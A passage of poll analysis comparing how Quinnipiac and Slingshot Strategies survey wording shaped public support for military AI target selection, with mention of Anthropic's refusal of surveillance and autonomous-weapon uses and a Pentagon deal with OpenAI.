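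The same people had sounded more hostile to AI in war when another question first described Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, its blacklisting, and the Pentagon's deal with its rival OpenAI. Opposition was the dominant response. Slingshot Strategies attributes the contrast to the difference between abstract and specific questions. But the questions differed at least as much in content, since one described uses of AI that a company had refused to permit and the other described a military success.

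The Quinnipiac interviews, in which a slight majority of adults and 56 percent of independents opposed AI target selection, ended on the day that Slingshot's began, so events between the two polls are unlikely to have changed people's minds. Quinnipiac's question included no reason for using AI and did not mention Iran, whereas Slingshot's included the military's claim that AI had made the pace possible. That claim is a mild necessity argument and may have won some support.

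The argument was only for AI that sorts data and identifies targets, not for weapons that attack without approval, so people who accepted it were accepting something close to the lowest level of autonomy. The strongest objections in the Slingshot survey came from people who cited civilian casualties, including those from the bombing of a girls' school, as evidence that AI targeting was already going wrong.
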